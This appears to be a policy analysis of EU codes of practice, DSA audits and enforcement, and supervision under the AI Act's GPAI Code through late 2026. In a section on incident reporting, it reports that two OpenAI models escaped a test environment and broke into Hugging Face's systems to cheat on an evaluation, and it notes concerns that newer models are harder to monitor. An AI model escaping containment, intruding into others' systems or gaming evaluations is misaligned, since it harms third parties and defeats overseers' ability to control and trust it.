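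In *Report March 2026* (2026), its seventh under the 2022 code, Meta said in a version updated that June that it had acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta may have become better at catching fake accounts, or people may have created more of them. Its estimate that fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of daily active people fits the second explanation better. These figures are also global, so a Slovak regulator can't use them to assess what happened in Slovakia. ERGA made a similar complaint about EU-wide figures in 2020.

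Meta added that it was still evaluating whether the practices in the report should apply to its products, given its January 2025 announcement about fact-checking. It also regularly reviews whether to adjust those practices as it introduces Community Notes. Its report on what it did in late 2025 is therefore a weak guide to what it will do next.

Researchers criticised earlier reports. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) evaluated what the same four companies reported for the first half of 2024. According to Interface, the evaluation found very limited efforts that lacked consistency and meaningful engagement. Interface also cites a review by Mündges and Park, who found that many answers were superficial or left out important aspects. Both evaluations concern the code before its conversion. It is too early to say whether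 the prospect of an audit has improved the reports, because that would take a similar evaluation of the newer ones.

The structural indicators were supposed to measure how much disinformation people in the EU see and whether the amount is falling. No company can measure this by counting its own labels and removals. Somebody would have to sample posts in the same way on every platform, in several countries, every year. In November 2025, Interface still described the available outcome indicators as patchy and platform-specific. Without better ones, a platform can show that it acted, but not that the code reduced disinformation.

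### Mystery shopping for hate speech

The hate speech code relies less on what platforms report about themselves, because monitoring reporters send the platforms test notices every year. CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech* calls this "mystery shopping".

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices during the first exercise under the revised code. They generally reviewed most of the notices within 24 hours, meeting their commitment to review at least half in that time, and gave feedback to the people who sent them.

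However, platforms classified many of the cases as disputed or incorrect, partly because some reporters had used the wrong channel. Such classifications could easily affect the result. For example, if reporters send 100 notices and a platform reviews 45 of them in time, its score is 45%. If 20 of the late notices are then excluded because of errors, the score rises to 56%, which is enough to pass.

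According to Interface, platforms removed a growing share of reported hate speech in the early monitoring rounds, but that share then levelled off and eventually fell.

### The first audits of code commitments

The hate speech code has 12 signatories, and European Commission's *First results published under revised code* lists the seven very large platforms among them whose commitments are subject to annual audits. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the accounting firm compared 23 audit reports from late 2025, the first round to include a DSA code. It found the following results for the seven:

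| Platform | Auditor's opinion on the hate speech code |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive, or positive with comments |
| Facebook and Instagram | None, because of ongoing Commission investigations |
| X | None, although the audit included hate speech |
| TikTok | Commitments not yet included in the audit |

Snapchat's auditor did not state an overall opinion. KPMG inferred one and describes it in both ways.

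The problems were concentrated in Commitment 2, which covers reviewing and possibly removing illegal hate speech. Every opinion auditors gave on terms and conditions, cooperation with other organisations, or awareness-raising was positive. This is not very surprising, since a company can show that it ran an educational campaign much more easily than that it handles hate speech well.

For YouTube and LinkedIn, the auditors linked their opinions on Commitment 2 to their opinions on Article 16 of the DSA, which requires platforms to give people a way to report illegal content. YouTube received a negative opinion on both. An auditor would have had to examine YouTube's reporting system even without the code, so the code seems to have added little to the most critical finding.

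The link also helps explain why YouTube could receive a negative opinion even though it was in a group of platforms that generally reviewed notices on time. The mystery shoppers measured speed, but Article 16 also covers matters such as how easily people can find and use the reporting system. The two checks also may not have covered exactly the same months.

Only three of the seven platforms received an opinion on the code. Facebook and Instagram received none because the Commission was already investigating them, so the services that worried officials most could go without an auditor's opinion. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expected reports on all seven in 2026.

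Auditors did not examine the disinformation code in that round. According to Compact, it entered the audits with the 2025–26 cycle, whose reports were due in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that companies had not yet published all of that year's documents, so it is too early to compare how well the platforms kept their disinformation commitments. The full set should show whether auditors test the platforms' figures or only confirm that the platforms reported them.

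### Auditors paid by the platforms

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, whom the platform chooses and pays. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting, which carried out X's first DSA audit, was more critical than other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. According to Albert, X did not work towards implementing FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO.

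In the next round, according to KPMG, every opinion on X's individual duties was positive or positive with comments. The overall opinion was still negative, but only because of the number of ongoing Commission investigations. X may have improved in some areas, and the two firms may have used different methods. But the episode gives other auditors a reason to be careful about criticising a client. Article 37 limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor but doesn't stop it from dropping one.

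Keeping a critical auditor may not change much either. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning but has no power to overrule the company.

Audit methods also vary. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared eight audits of the tools that influencers use to disclose paid posts, and found striking inconsistencies in what the auditors measured and how they defined compliance. Some of the disinformation code's commitments, such as those on media literacy and safe design, are more complex than ad disclosure, so two auditors could easily reach different conclusions about the same company.

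Overall opinions are even harder to interpret. In 2025, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, yet 79% of their opinions on individual duties were positive and 6% were negative. A reader could cite the same reports as evidence that platforms mostly fail or that they mostly comply.

### The Commission as facilitator and enforcer

In a policy brief for Interface, Lena-Maria Böswald warns that without stronger monitoring the codes may remain "performative rather than impactful". Companies declare their own compliance, and nobody has a consistent way to judge the quality of the audits. Böswald wants measurable indicators, independent monitoring with enough resources, and a clear framework for auditors.

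She also points out that a platform can drop its promises on fact-checking, receive a positive opinion on the rest, and use it to defend its compliance. The opinion would be accurate but could mislead anyone who had not compared the platform's old and new subscription documents.

She also criticises the Commission's own role. It influences which subjects get a code, encourages companies to write one, endorses the result, and then enforces the DSA against the same companies. No independent body reviews whether the drafting was fair or the code is good enough. If the disinformation code proved ineffective, the Commission would have to criticise something it had spent years promoting.

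This worry about incentives is reasonable. The European Board for Digital Services offers some protection because it shares in the assessment. It also helps that the enforcer knows what the drafters meant by each commitment. So far there is no clear case of the Commission going easy on a platform because it followed a code, but this is weak reassurance because the codes have hardly featured in enforcement.

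### DSA decisions have relied on the statute

By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and 15 of these had led to investigations, according to KPMG. Three had concluded. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive personal data, both through binding commitments. The third ended in a EUR 120 million fine for X in December 2025, which Compact attributes to poor advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge system.

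The Commission has since fined the marketplace AliExpress EUR 550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It has also issued preliminary findings, which are provisional and give the company a chance to respond:

- Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes findings on researchers' access to data and, for Meta, on its systems for reporting content and appealing decisions.
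- The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* reports a finding in proceedings under Articles 28, 34 and 35 about keeping young children off Facebook and Instagram. Despite the headline, it was preliminary.
- EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 18 November reports findings against TikTok's "For You" feed.

All these cases reportedly rest on duties in the DSA, and none appears to rest on a code. This does not show that the Commission ignores codes, because there is no code for marketplaces and the one on age-appropriate design was never finished. Officials also have less need for a code where the statute is fairly precise, as it is on advertising records.

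A code would matter most in a case about whether a signatory had done enough against hate speech or disinformation under Article 35. The Commission would have to decide how much credit to give a platform for following a code after withdrawing from many of its commitments. It did not settle that question in any of these decisions, so the codes remain largely untested as a benchmark for mitigation.

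The Commission may also lack the staff to pursue many such cases. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* of 4 November 2026 described the Commission's DSA enforcement as understaffed.

### What AI companies send, and what the public sees

Signatories of the GPAI Code's safety chapter send the AI Office their safety frameworks, reports on their models, and reports of serious incidents. Under the transparency chapter, providers instead keep the documentation ready and hand it over when the AI Office asks.

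The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how companies must divide responsibility for risk in their frameworks among four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means checking that the company's risk management works. It is the closest the code comes to an audit, although the company organises it itself. The report includes a detailed checklist because its authors thought this measure needed the most clarification. Providers that read the code in 2025 may have had to guess at some of these details.

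AI companies have started using the incident channel. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models did so to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Without a duty to report, officials might have had to learn of the incident from the press or from Hugging Face.

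The public gets far less information, because the code expects signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. Companies may choose to publish more. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that two days before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly outlined how its work matched the code. This was OpenAI's own description, and no auditor had to confirm it.

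The DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments and their auditors' reports, as the European Ombudsman has noted. These can be long, legalistic and incomplete, but a journalist can still learn from them that YouTube's auditor gave it a negative opinion. No similar document covers whether Google keeps its promises under the GPAI Code.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A full report on a dangerous model might explain how testers got around its safeguards, which would help others do the same. That argument does not apply to information such as how much electricity a model uses. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry on this subject in October 2026 and, in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), urged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives.

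### External evaluation is different from an audit

The GPAI Code requires outside experts to evaluate many of the most capable models, and it is tempting to treat this as the AI equivalent of the DSA's annual audit. But the two checks have different purposes:

| | DSA annual audit | External evaluation under the GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A duty in the statute | A commitment in a voluntary code |
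| Main question | Has the platform kept its legal duties and the code commitments it accepted? | What can this model do, and how risky is it? |
| Timing | At least once a year | For new models, unless they are similarly safe to ones already assessed |
| Result | A public report with an opinion | Evidence for the provider's risk assessment |
| Company's response | A public plan, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation | A decision on whether the risks are acceptable |

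An outside laboratory might test whether a model helps people make nerve agents and find that it does not. The laboratory would have no particular reason to notice if the developer had failed to name anyone responsible for risk or to record the times it broke its own framework. An auditor would look for these failures, but might not know how to test a model for knowledge of nerve agents.

The audit is better than the evaluation at finding a company that doesn't keep its promises, but probably worse at finding a dangerous model before release. The GPAI Code has no independent check for broken promises, so most of that work falls to the AI Office. The DSA makes each platform pay for its own audit, whereas checking whether a signatory follows the GPAI Code takes public staff and money.

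In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter criticising this reliance on companies' own statements. Their supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

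Interface had made a similar complaint about the disinformation code a year earlier. The problem may be harder to solve for AI, since outsiders can at least look at what a platform recommends to its users but cannot see how much computation a company used to train a model.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes supervision as very cooperative during the first year that the AI Act's duties applied. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and issue fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

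At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned the Commission's strongest power, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, and said that providers needed to get their advanced models under control. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

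A recall would be hard to justify without good technical evidence, and the team that would gather it is small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is roughly one person for each of the 33 or so models above the Act's computing threshold in July 2025, not counting newer ones. The staff might have to read a company's framework, check its tests and investigate an incident at the same time.

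The AI Office has tried to widen its sources of information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The whistleblower tool could be especially useful because an employee may know that a company skipped a test that its model report describes in detail. However, the tool does not itself protect employees from being fired for reporting, and the code may offer little protection to those in the United States. The channel for companies that build on models is useful because they can often see when a model behaves differently from its documentation, but they may be reluctant to complain about a supplier they depend on.

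It is too early to judge these channels. They could be judged by how many reports they receive and how many of those lead to an investigation.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them complicated. Providers of models that the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

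Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

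The question about access matters because an external evaluation can be superficial. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product will learn less than one who can also test the model with its safeguards switched off. By comparing the companies' answers, the Commission could find out which of them take this part of the code seriously.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv had found that a year after the duty took effect, many developers had published only brief summaries or none.

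Dozens of companies had received requests by 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to ensure that companies met their obligations.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can first send a further request, and ignoring that request can lead to a fine. The Commission can also require specific measures. Fines for breaking the main duties are the last resort.

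In November, Uuk's newsletter reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It was still gathering information then, while the open letter was urging it to use the rest of its powers.

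Four months without an AI fine is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Under the DSA, the Commission did not fine X until more than two years after the strictest duties began to apply to the first platforms.

### Have signatories received better treatment?

The Commission had said it would focus on adherence to the code when supervising signatories, and that companies that had not signed it might receive more questions. Public evidence does not yet show whether this has happened.

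Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months, and did not mention the code as a reason. Signing may have made such dialogue more likely, since signatories regularly send documents to the AI Office. But she did not say which companies had received requests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had.

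In August, 21 companies were listed as signatories of the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the more than 30 companies that received copyright questions must have been non-signatories. This does not prove that officials singled out non-signatories, because most of the world's AI developers have not signed the code, and the Commission said it chose companies that had ignored its questions or had not published a summary required of every provider.

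Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted all three chapters, and they are the two companies known to have received further questions in November. Their incidents, which included a model breaking into another company's systems, explain the questions better than anything in the code does.

A subtler difference may be what officials ask non-signatories to prove. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The AI Act requires providers to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the chapters are only one interpretation of those duties. If officials use the chapters as a checklist for all providers, a company such as Meta cannot entirely escape the code by refusing to sign it. However, this is Mätzler's summary, and the AI Office's own wording may have been more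 careful.

A fair comparison would need companies with similar models and safety records, some that signed the code and some that did not. Meta is the obvious non-signatory to include, but officials cannot yet apply the same rules to all its models, because the older ones have until August 2027 to comply.
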